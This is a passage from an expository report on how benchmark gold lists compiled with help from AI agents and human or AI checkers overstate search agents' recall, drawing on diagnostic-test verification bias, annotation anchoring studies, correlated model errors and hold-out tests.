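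The typhoid example from Storey and colleagues also covers a reference test that gives false alarms. If the reference is right for 85% of ill people and 85% of healthy people, and a fifth of those tested have typhoid, about 41% of the people it labels ill are healthy. The new test correctly labels most of these people healthy, but each of those results counts as a miss, so its apparent sensitivity drops to 51%. When they gave the two tests a correlation of 0.7, the figure rose to 79%, almost the true value, because the increase from the correlation nearly cancelled the drop from the false alarms.

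Wrong entries on a gold list also lower measured recall when the agent doesn't return them. If the human check missed ten wrong companies and the typical agent returned none of them, its measured recall on the one-proposer list would fall from 81% to 70%. A careless check can therefore hide some of the inflation caused by the shared bias, and a more careful one can raise measured recall even though the agent hasn't changed.

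#### Checking only what the test flags

Prostate cancer screening is prone to verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold. If researchers count only the cancers these biopsies confirm, the blood test appears to catch every cancer, because nobody looked for cancer in the men it cleared. Similarly, if people check only one agent's suggestions and then grade that agent against the results, nobody has looked for the items it missed.

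In 1983 Begg and Greenes showed that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. They also derived corrections, which require assumptions about how doctors choose whom to verify. Such a correction needs biopsies from some men with low readings. If those biopsies find only a few cancers, each one represents many undetected cases, so the estimate becomes unstable.

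#### Sharing a source of information

Incorporation bias arises when the test being evaluated is part of the reference used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if doctors decided to operate on it, but doctors often rely on scans to make that decision. The equivalent for a gold list is grading an agent against items it proposed. Removing the agent's own contributions prevents this, but doesn't remove errors it shares with the other contributors.

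In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the AI received. As far as the reviewers could find, the AI's output never influenced the human readings, so there was no incorporation bias. But both the human and the AI miss inflammation that does not show up in the image.

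One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92% when researchers compared it with people reading the same X-rays, but 48% in another study that used a separate three-dimensional scan as the reference. Alkhattab and Bokhary caution that the studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap. A shared search index could affect search agents in the same way as the shared X-rays, because two agents built on unrelated language models would both miss a company whose pages the index lacks.

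Statistical corrections are of limited use here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several methods that adjust for a reference's known error rates. All of them performed poorly when the new test and the reference were dependent, because the methods were designed for cases where the two are independent.

#### Rechecking only the disputes

Discrepant analysis is meant to correct an imperfect reference by using a third test to settle the cases on which the reference and the new test disagree. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test When a Gold Standard Does Not Exist* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) shows the problem with this method using results from 324 patients tested for chlamydia. Cell culture, the reference, found 23 infections. The new test, which detects antigens (molecules from the bacterium that antibodies bind to), found 20 of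 these, for a sensitivity of 87%.

The two tests disagreed on ten patients. Seven were positive on the new test but negative by culture, and a DNA test confirmed that four of them were infected. The other three were positive by culture but negative on the new test, and the DNA test found one of them uninfected. After these changes, the reference included 26 infections, of which the new test had found 24, so its sensitivity rose to 92%. Rechecking disputes can never lower the new test's score, because each recheck either leaves the reference unchanged or changes it to agree with the new test.

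Nobody had yet rechecked the 294 patients whom both tests cleared, and the DNA test found infections in two of them. Alonzo and Pepe then counted as infected anyone whom either culture or the DNA test flagged, regardless of the new test's result. This gave 29 infections and a sensitivity of 83%, lower than the original figure. If the DNA test had found infections in nine of the 294 (about 3%), the sensitivity would have been 67%.

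Estimates from discrepant analysis remain too high even if a perfect third test settles the disputes, as Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. The same is true of gold lists. If flawless human experts review every company that the typical agent submits but the even seed of 30 companies lacks, they correctly accept all 43. The agent then has 62 of the 73 companies on the list, and its measured recall rises from 62% to 84%. Lan and colleagues' merchant list grows in a similar way when experts verify what a newly graded system finds.

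The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using results altered by discrepant analysis. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by rechecking only disputed cases, and wants researchers to recheck at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. Alonzo and Pepe suggest an inexpensive method: retest a random sample of the patients who tested negative on both tests, then scale up the result. A clinic can draw that sample because it has a specimen from every patient. Nobody has a comparable pool of companies missing from both the gold list and the agent's results, and a random sample of web pages would contain hardly any of them.

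## What checking by humans or by a second AI does and does not repair

Builders of AI-assisted gold lists usually rely on a check by people or another model to make the list reliable. Removing wrong entries this way takes fairly little work, because the checker only has to read about a proposed company to decide whether it belongs on the semiconductor list. Finding missing companies takes more work, because the checker has to search the web again, including places where the proposer didn't look. A checker who can only accept or reject names can't add those companies, even if every entry left on the list is correct.

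Some procedures therefore also ask checkers to add missing items. The most detailed evidence on whether checkers actually add them comes from datasets of annotated text that predate current language models. Someone can read a fixed text in full, unlike the web, and compile a nearly complete list of the correct items.

### People revising a machine-drafted list

DocRED, released in 2019, is a dataset for relation extraction, the task of finding facts in a text such as who directed a film or where someone was born. Each of its 5,053 Wikipedia articles mentions about 20 people, places and other entities. Checking an article in full would mean considering 96 possible relations for each of hundreds of pairs of entities, so software first drafted a list of relations, using an extraction model and Wikidata, a collaborative database. Annotators then removed the wrong relations and were told to add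 the missing ones.

In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) relabelled 96 DocRED articles from scratch. Two experts independently examined every pair of entities, which took about half an hour per article, and settled their disagreements. Together with the relations already in DocRED, this gave 3,308 relations. The software's draft had contained 1,167 of them, and the annotators who revised it had added only 47. Of the 2,141 relations missing from the draft, 2,094 were still missing after the revision, which is 97.8%, although the paper's text gives 95.7%.

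The draft also favoured popular types of relation (those among the 100 most used in Wikidata). It contained 41% of the popular relations and 30% of the others. Popular types made up 56.5% of the draft, 55.7% of the revised list and 48.8% of the list made from scratch. Most of the annotators' 47 additions were of less popular types, but there were too few of them to change the balance much.

The additions were also unusually easy to spot. About 45% of them linked two entities in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of all the missing relations. In an article about the actor Michael Imperioli, the draft included his roles in *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not those in *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, and the annotators didn't add them, although the article mentions all four in much the same way. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the task. Confirming a proposed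 relation means checking one pair of entities, while finding a missing one means checking many pairs, which the draft was supposed to spare the annotators.

Five extraction models scored far lower on the fuller list. Recall for the best four fell from 57–61% to 28–30%. For ATLOP, one of the four, recall fell from 59% to 30%, while precision rose from 66% to 90% because many of its apparent mistakes were correct relations missing from DocRED. These figures imply that ATLOP found only about 12% of the relations missing from DocRED, compared with 59% of those listed.

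The popularity of relation types explains very little of that gap. ATLOP's recall was 13 points higher on popular types than on the others, which by itself would have raised its measured recall by about one point. Correcting only the list's visible skew toward popular types would have left almost all of the inflation in place.

Training explains much more of the halving of recall on DocRED. The models had learned from other DocRED articles with the same kind of gaps, and the usual training method treats every unlisted relation as false. In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained the same model separately on the original labels and on a more complete set. Its recall on the same test articles was 32% with the original labels and 69% with the fuller ones. Search agents don't normally train on the gold lists used to grade them, so the DocRED result is a poor guide to how much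 a search benchmark overstates recall. The annotators' failure to fill the gaps is more likely to recur in search benchmarks.

### Better proposers filled the gaps

Tan and colleagues produced their fuller labels by having three newer extraction models propose candidate relations. People accepted or rejected these candidates but were not asked to search for missing relations. For the test articles, the team then retrained the models on the results and repeated the process. They also added relations that follow logically from others (for example, if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling).

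On the 96 articles that Huang and colleagues' experts had relabelled from scratch, Tan and colleagues added 2,067 relations to DocRED, almost the same number as the experts (2,057). Tan and colleagues then reviewed both sets of additions and counted 76 errors in their own and 293 in the experts'. They were comparing their own work with a rival's, but some of the errors are clear. In an article about a school, for example, the experts had recorded former pupils' years of attendance as their dates of birth and death. Even if all 293 errors are removed from the experts' list, DocRED's original annotators restored only about 2.5% of the missing relations.

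Under the new method, two rounds of checking took 15 minutes per article, compared with 40 minutes for annotation from scratch. In both DocRED and its revision, the completeness of the list depended almost entirely on what the software proposed.

The second round also shows how little a human check reveals about omissions. People had approved every entry added in the first round, but the retrained models then proposed more relations. People accepted only 43% of these, compared with 79% in the first round, yet each article still gained another six relations. The similar totals of the two methods also do not establish that either list is complete, because each may contain relations that the other lacks.

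### Corrected answers stay close to the suggestion

People also let through wrong suggestions that they would not have written themselves. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser identifies which other word that word depends on and the type of link, such as subject or object. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both are right.

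The researchers made three gold standards for the same 360 sentences. For one, a trained annotator analysed each sentence from scratch and a colleague corrected the result. For the other two, annotators corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG, without knowing where the analysis had come from. The parsers' labelled attachment scores were:

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written and corrected by people | 82.29 | 82.05 |
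| Turbo's output, corrected by people | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, corrected by people | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored almost the same against the human standard. Each scored about six points higher than that, on average, against its own corrected output, and about two and a half points higher against the other's. Grading each parser only against the other's corrected output would therefore have removed about 60% of the six-point gain.

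Some of the remaining gain may be legitimate. A fifth annotator compared the standards wherever they differed, again without knowing their origin. When reviewers had approved a choice that only one parser made and that differed from the human standard, the annotator preferred the human version in 78% to 81% of cases. When both parsers had agreed on a choice that differed from the human one, the annotator preferred the human attachment in only 58% of cases and the human label in only 52%. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review what several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch.

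Every word in these standards has an answer, so none of the gain comes from missing items. The same anchoring could affect borderline entries on a gold list. If a proposer counts a Singapore sales office as a presence in Southeast Asia, a checker may accept it, and an agent with the same interpretation then gets credit.

### People checking language models' suggestions

Later experiments also found that people's labels shift towards language models' suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes, such as reasons for getting a Covid vaccine. Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's tags had an F1 score of 0.47 when graded against the tags of people working unaided, but the same GPT-4 tags scored 0.79 when graded against those of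 people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

Suggestions also changed which themes looked common. People working unaided found four quotes that mentioned basing decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Voting by five people offered little protection because all five saw the same suggestions. The two models agreed with each other (F1 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided crowd, so a standard built with one model's suggestions might also raise the other's score.

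The task was subjective, and the unaided crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, so some of the rise may reflect good suggestions. A question such as whether a company has a factory in Malaysia leaves less room for interpretation, but checkers miss errors in factual work too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that could be detected only by applying the rules for which figures count.

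Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. They only had to copy a number from a table on the same screen, which is a small task compared with finding a company that no one has listed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, and offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

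People working without AI also miss cases. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker. Their labels were more than 90% precise for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only around 50%. A language model found some of the cases they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The annotators recorded their own judgments before seeing the model's output. The same order would let AI add to a gold list without influencing how people compiled it.

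Some material can go unexamined even after several human and AI checks. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a literature review in which four screening workflows sorted about 1,130 records. All four dropped the same 209, so nobody read those papers in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 would have kept 13 of them. The researchers reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two deserved a full reading. They had already finalized the set of papers used to calculate recall.

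### AI reviewers

A second model can review a list faster than people can, but it also has difficulty finding omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on 240 constructed questions with known complete answers. Each model received a draft answer key and had to list entries to remove and add. Some keys contained two planted wrong entries, while others lacked two correct ones. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored somewhat more, but only by also proposing many unsupported entries.

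The models in that test had no supporting material. Showing a stronger model the full pool of candidates changed the size of the gap but not its direction. A reviewer that can search the web might restore more.

A second AI can still miss omissions when it has the complete source. AI scribes write up medical consultations from a transcript, so a reviewer can compare the note with everything that was said. *One note in three* (2026) tested how well language models separated faulty notes from clean ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the faulty notes had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes left something out. Its companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes. None made the models reliable enough to use on individual notes.

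The reviewer did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. For a gold list drawn from the web, the equivalent would be for the reviewer to run a fresh search and build its own list before looking at the draft.

Human reviewers may miss omissions and factual errors at more similar rates than AI reviewers do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. DocRED's annotators restored only about 2% of the missing relations. A doctor reading a patient's question probably has a good idea of what the reply should contain, whereas DocRED's annotators had hundreds of pairs to search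 and no reason to suspect any of them. An industry analyst who already knows the semiconductor companies in Penang would be closer to the doctor's position than a crowdworker would.

AI reviewers also make mistakes about the entries they do see. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors at judging whether passages were relevant to a query. The models wrongly called 19% to 45% of the passages relevant and wrongly rejected only 2% to 11%. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so a list builder could not use their confidence to find the mistakes.

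Seeing an earlier verdict can make a model less likely to correct an error. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Duricic (2026) gave models the wrong label for items with known human labels. This blocked 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgments into errors. Telling the models to disregard the label reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove the overall effect. A second AI reviewer is therefore more useful if it doesn't see whether the first one accepted an item.

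### Agreement between two agents

In Jeong's check for *Ko-WideSearch*, a second agent runs a fresh search to list the members of a set, and its list must match the builder's table with an F1 of at least 0.7. But two agents can agree closely on an incomplete list if they both have trouble finding the same items.

Two of the typical agents from the earlier example, which do much better on easy companies than on hard ones, each list 62 of the 100 companies on average, and an average of 50.2 appear on both lists. The F1 between the lists is 2 × 50.2 / (62 + 62), or 0.81, so the builder's list easily passes a check against the second agent's list. But each agent has missed 38 companies, and about 26 are on neither list.

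If two agents each found a random 65% of the companies, their lists would be slightly more complete. But the lists would have only about 42 companies in common, for an F1 of 0.65, so the builder's list would fail the check.

This happens because agreement is subject to the same error as measured recall. If neither agent submits wrong items and both have the same true recall, the F1 between their lists equals the recall either would get if the other's list were the gold list. By the covariance formula, this equals their true recall only if their finds are uncorrelated. A threshold of 0.7 would then require each agent to find about 70% of the true set. When both agents favour easy items, the F1 exceeds their true recall, so much less complete lists can pass.

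The second agent helps more if the builder adds the extra companies it finds to the list, because a comparison alone leaves the list unchanged. In the example, the combined list has 74 companies, and a third typical agent's measured recall on it is 76%, down from 81% on either list alone but still well above its true recall of 62%.

An agreement check is stronger where one official page lists every member, as for many of Jeong's closed sets. Once an agent finds the page, no member is much harder to find than another. A poor match then suggests that one agent missed or misread the page, and a good match suggests that both found the full list. They could still agree on a wrong list if both copied the same outdated page.

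Agreement among people is also misleading if they have all seen the same suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface highlighted those tags in advance. The rise reflects the shared suggestions, so a list builder could not treat it as five independent confirmations.

### Scoring systems with a judge they already use

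Even a separate AI checker may share the biases of the systems it helps grade. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that language-model judges favoured search systems that used language models to rank results, and were more lenient than human judges. If a lenient judge lets wrong entries onto a gold list, an agent that makes the same mistakes can get a higher measured recall.

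Dietz and colleagues simulated an extreme case with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. They used the top 60 systems from TREC's 2024 track on finding documents for language models to answer from. UMBRELA and human assessors ranked the original systems similarly, disagreeing about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.84).

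The researchers then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated the systems again, once with those grades and once with human ones. The two evaluations now disagreed on 18% of pairs, and the correlation fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, it was 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

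Reordering results by UMBRELA's grades also improved the systems' scores under human judgments, so UMBRELA was useful as a component. But it was a poor judge of systems that already used its grades. The simulation overstates the problem for gold lists, because every system used the same grades that later determined its score. An agent that filters its results with a model similar to the list's checker would share only some of the checker's errors.

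## Which items search agents tend to miss together

A gold list inflates an agent's recall only if the agent and the proposer tend to miss the same items. Few experiments record misses item by item, but several provide data close enough to show roughly how strong this tendency is and what causes it.

### How often agents fail together

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*, all with the same search tool and the same fixed collection of pages. GLM 5.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered 69%. Of these two, only GLM 5.1 was right on 109 questions and only Kimi K2.6 on 68, so both must have been wrong on about 147. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have failed together on about 66.

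That is a correlation of 0.48, close to the 0.5 between the two typical agents in the semiconductor example. If each question were an item and GLM 5.1 had proposed the gold list, Kimi K2.6's measured recall would be 82%, 13 points above its true recall. The comparison is loose because an agent can find the evidence and still answer wrongly. In about half of its failures, Kimi K2.6 had retrieved at least one of the decisive pages.

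Language models also share mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These results make shared misses plausible but don't demonstrate them, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same company.

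Pan and colleagues traced three agents searching for papers on deep reinforcement learning for video summarisation, a query with 11 papers on its gold list. PaperScout found all 11. SPAR missed three, and PaSa missed the same three plus one more. If their misses had been random, SPAR and PaSa would have shared about one. The researchers picked this query as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Queries on which all three agents found nothing from the gold list were rare, at 20 of 1,111.

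### Papers outside the search tool's top hundred

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find papers that their search tool ranks low. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with 207 of their computer science projects. The benchmark has 894 research questions from these projects, and an agent must find the helpful papers among about 191,000.

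Simpler AI tools, not search agents, proposed the gold papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each finished paper and suggested the most influential works that paper cited. To find helpful papers that the project had not cited, the team used BM25 and an embedding model, which ranks documents by closeness in meaning. Gemini 3.6 Flash then narrowed these to ten candidates per question. The researchers accepted or rejected each candidate and could add others.

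The gold lists for 687 questions about a project's subfields depend heavily on these tools, because the project never cited 44% of the listed papers. The other 207 questions, about each project's central problem, are a cleaner test, because the projects had cited 95.5% of the gold papers and Gemini had suggested only about a quarter of the cited papers that the researchers credited.

The agents searched with a different embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2. Across all 894 questions, its top 100 results for the original question contained 70% of the gold papers. The table shows the share of gold papers each agent placed in its top 20.

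| Agent | All gold papers | Gold papers in the search tool's top 100 | Other gold papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, up to five rounds of searches | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| o3, longer research procedure | 36% | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, matching text patterns | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The first two agents recovered almost none of the papers outside the top 100, although they could reword the question and search again. Their first search, which used the question as written, found about two-thirds of the gold papers they came across. About half of the gold papers never appeared in any of their searches. The third agent did not use the embedding model, but it found too little overall for its results to show whether a different search method would help.

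These figures show how much recall could be inflated. Suppose list builders had taken candidates only from the search tool's top 100, and the researchers had judged them the same way. Every paper on the list would be correct, but the list would lack 30% of the gold papers. The first agent's recall would then be 57% instead of 41%, and the second's 48% instead of 36%.

The search tool's 70% is probably too high, because similar tools had proposed many of the uncited gold papers. On the cleaner set of 207 questions, its top 100 contained 62%. GPT-4.1 and o3 are also old models. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran newer ones on the central questions of 23 projects whose papers came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. With the same search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol came across 58% of the gold papers and GPT-4.1 came across 42%. Recognising what might inspire a project is harder than checking a fact about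 a company, so agents may miss less on ordinary list questions.

### Shared search tools and similar queries

Agents that share a search engine may all miss the pages it ranks low, as well as those it doesn't index. When Chen and colleagues used the full *BrowseComp-Plus* questions as queries, BM25's top 100 results contained 6% of the documents that establish the answers, compared with 56% for the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Agents that all rely on a weak search tool will struggle to find many of the same documents.

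Commercial products have less of their search setup in common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that each platform uses its own search engine, and that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek send several queries at once while Claude sends one at a time. Benchmarks often give every agent the same search tool for a fair comparison, which removes one source of variety. If the list builders also used that tool, the list will favour items the tool ranks highly.

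What an agent finds depends on its queries as well as its search tool. Liu and colleagues tested six agents with the same tool, and the share of decisive pages they retrieved ranged from 52% to 79%. That difference must come from their queries. On 366 of the 830 questions, some agents found decisive evidence and others found none.

Similar models may also write similar queries. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) scored the similarity of such answers at 0.86 within one model, 0.75 between models and 0.66 between people. Switching models therefore adds some variety, though less than asking different people would. Neither paper measured search queries. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that models made more varied claims when they could draw on retrieved documents,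 so search agents may be less alike than these unaided answers suggest.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested search queries that six models wrote for the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions. Each model's queries retrieved fewer of the gold documents than the original questions did, by 7 to 13 points. All six models shared this weakness, but they didn't necessarily miss the same documents.

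In the video summarisation example, PaSa and SPAR both began by searching for surveys or literature reviews, and both missed the same three papers. PaperScout found two of them with a slightly different query, a plain search for "reinforcement learning" and "video summarization", and reached the third through a citation.

### Stopping early

In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents found most of their useful evidence in the first few searches. The ones that failed kept searching without finding the rest, and their runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. This suggests that, at least for questions with one answer, giving up early is not the main reason agents all miss the items that take longest to find.

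Stopping too early may matter more for list questions, because an agent that has found 30 companies has a presentable answer and no sign that others exist. In Pan and colleagues' comparison on ScholarQuest-100, GPT-5.6-Sol made 64 tool calls per question and found 65% of the listed papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 32 and found 42%. But DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 61 calls and found only 36%, so extra searching doesn't help much if the search queries are poor.

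Agents may also look at too few of the results they get. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, returning more results per search raised recall by 9 to 11 points. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Even if those three had found entirely different papers, they would together have missed about a quarter of the papers the experts cited.

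### Obscure items and other likely blind spots

Some evidence suggests that different agents have similar trouble finding obscure items. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines' sources overlap more on niche subjects, where the engines rely on a few review sites and discussion threads. Several engines could easily miss the same small company if none of those sites mention it. Pan and colleagues also saw agents favour popular papers. When asked for papers that test a particular method on a well-known image dataset, the agents returned famous papers about the dataset instead.

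Search agents and gold lists are also both likely to miss papers whose relevance is clear only from the full text, such as a paper whose abstract doesn't mention the relevant experiment. Kim, Lee and colleagues let a GPT-4.1 agent read beyond the abstracts of papers it had found, and its recall changed by at most 4 points. But its search tool covered only titles and abstracts, so the extra reading could not bring up a paper whose abstract gave no hint of its relevance. The AI judges used to build the *ScholarQuest* lists also saw only titles and abstracts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but do not estimate how many papers it affects.

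Agents plausibly neglect items documented only in other languages, though these experiments do not test this. For example, an English query for semiconductor companies may not find the Japanese annual report that mentions a Singapore office. Agents may also depend on ready-made lists, such as directories and "top 50" articles, and miss companies that those lists omit. PaSa's and SPAR's searches for surveys fit this explanation, but they are only one case.

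### Different answers can hide the same blind spots

AI search products often give quite different answers to the same prompt. In *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Two answers from the same engine had 60% of their combined items in common on average, and switching engines changed the ranked lists more than rerunning one did. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. Engines overlap even less in the pages they cite. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), two engines answering the same prompt cited no page in common in 85% of comparisons.

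Low overlap between agents' sources is weak evidence that the agents miss different items, because different pages can mention the same company and a single tool's sources vary between runs. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) reports that when four AI research tools were each run twice, each tool's two sets of sources overlapped by only 12% to 28%.

Short answers can also differ by chance, even when both agents miss the same items. Suppose two agents each name six companies at random from the 60 easy ones in the semiconductor example. Their answers will share less than one company on average, but neither will include a hard one. If the first agent's six companies become the gold list, the second agent's measured recall averages 10%, although its true recall is 6%.

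Correct items that only one agent finds are better evidence of independence. Kimi K2.6 solved 68 questions that GLM 5.1, a generally stronger agent, failed to solve. Agents searching the same collection of papers can also find substantially different shares of it. On ScholarQuest-100, GPT-5.6-Sol's recall was 23 points above the next-best model's. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote shorter queries than Gemini 3.1 Pro and found 17 new candidates per search, compared with Gemini's 7. Pan and colleagues had given GPT-5.6-Sol a special prompt for keyword searches, which may explain part of the difference.

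Questions with fixed answers leave less room for shared misses. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching engines added less than half as much disagreement on prompts with stable answers as on open-ended ones. Officially bounded sets, such as those in *Ko-WideSearch*, should leave even less room for shared misses, but none of these experiments directly compares shared misses on closed and open lists.

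### What happens as agents improve

A gold list that AI systems helped build reflects what those systems could find at the time. Suppose a newer agent finds 95% of the easy semiconductor companies and 60% of the hard ones, for a true recall of 81%. If it is graded against the 62-company list from one typical proposer, about 25 of the correct companies it finds count as errors because they are missing from the list. The newer agent's measured F1 is then 78%, below the typical agent's 81%, even though its true F1 is 90% and the typical agent's is 77%. Measured recall is still higher for the newer agent, at 90% against 81%, but this gap is only half of the true improvement in recall.

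Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the model that supplied the key. Stronger models were underrated because they lost marks whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

Results for *PaperScout* show how heavily an incomplete list can penalise correct finds. Its precision was 44% on a benchmark with expert-curated lists, but only 11.5% on one with lists derived automatically from published papers. Language models rated the relevance of its results almost equally on the two benchmarks, at 2.6 and 2.5 out of 3. Much of the low precision on the automatic lists is therefore probably due to relevant papers missing from them. Despite the omissions, PaperScout still had the highest precision and recall of the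 systems tested on those lists.

Rebuilding a list with newer agents would reduce the error, because they miss fewer items. If the proposer and the graded agent each find 90% of the true set, even a correlation of 0.8 between their misses inflates recall by only 8 points, compared with 19 in the original example. But the correlation may rise as agents improve. If the pattern that Kim, Garg and colleagues found in multiple-choice answers extends to search, choosing a proposer from a different developer will do less to prevent shared misses among the strongest agents than among weaker ones.

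## Experiments that measure the advantage of contributing to the list

An agent that helps write a gold list gets credit for correct items that only it found, while an equally good agent tested later loses marks for correct items that the list lacks. Researchers have measured this advantage by removing one system's contributions from a list and grading that system again.

### The hold-out test

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, investigated whether TREC's pools gave trustworthy and fair results, and the hold-out test comes from that work. It has four steps:

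1. Grade a contributor's answer against the full gold list.
2. Remove the items that only this contributor proposed, keeping any that another contributor also proposed.
3. Grade the same answer against the shortened list.
4. Compare the two scores, then repeat the process for each of the other contributors.

The shortened list is roughly what the builders would have had without that contributor, so the second score shows how a newcomer would score on the benchmark. Research groups often submit several versions of one system, and removing one version's unique finds leaves on the list anything the other versions also found. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter test that removes everything only one group contributed. For lists built by AI agents, the equivalent would be to remove everything found only by agents that run on the same model.

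Suppose three typical agents propose the companies for the semiconductor list. The list has 79 companies. Each agent found 62 companies, all of which are on the list, so each agent's measured recall is 78%. Removing the companies that only the first agent found shrinks the list to 74. The first agent found 56 of these, so its recall falls to 76%.

The held-out agent's disadvantage is larger than that 2-point drop, because the shorter list also raises the other two agents' recall from 78% to 84%. The held-out agent now trails two equally good agents by 8 points, so rankings are worth comparing as well as scores. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) ranks all the systems on both lists and records how many places the held-out team's systems fall.

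The test requires a record of who proposed each item, but some methods of building a list don't produce one. For some TREC collections, a program learned from each judgment and chose the next document for the assessor, so, as Voorhees points out, no relevant document belongs to a single contributor. Organisers can rerun the process without one team, but the program tends to find that team's documents anyway.

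### Answer points from ten AI systems

Bragg and colleagues ran a hold-out test on ScholarQA-CS2, whose answer keys consist of points that an LLM extracted from the answers of ten AI systems. For each of five of these systems with competitive coverage scores, they built new answer keys from the other nine systems' answers and recalculated its score.

Three systems (Asta Scholar QA with tables, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review) lost 2.5 points on average, too much to attribute to chance. OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity Sonar Deep Research each lost less than a point, which could easily be chance. In separate experiments with answer keys drawn from only four systems, the average loss was 5 points. When more systems contribute to a key, each item in it is more likely to have a second source, so removing one system removes less from the key.

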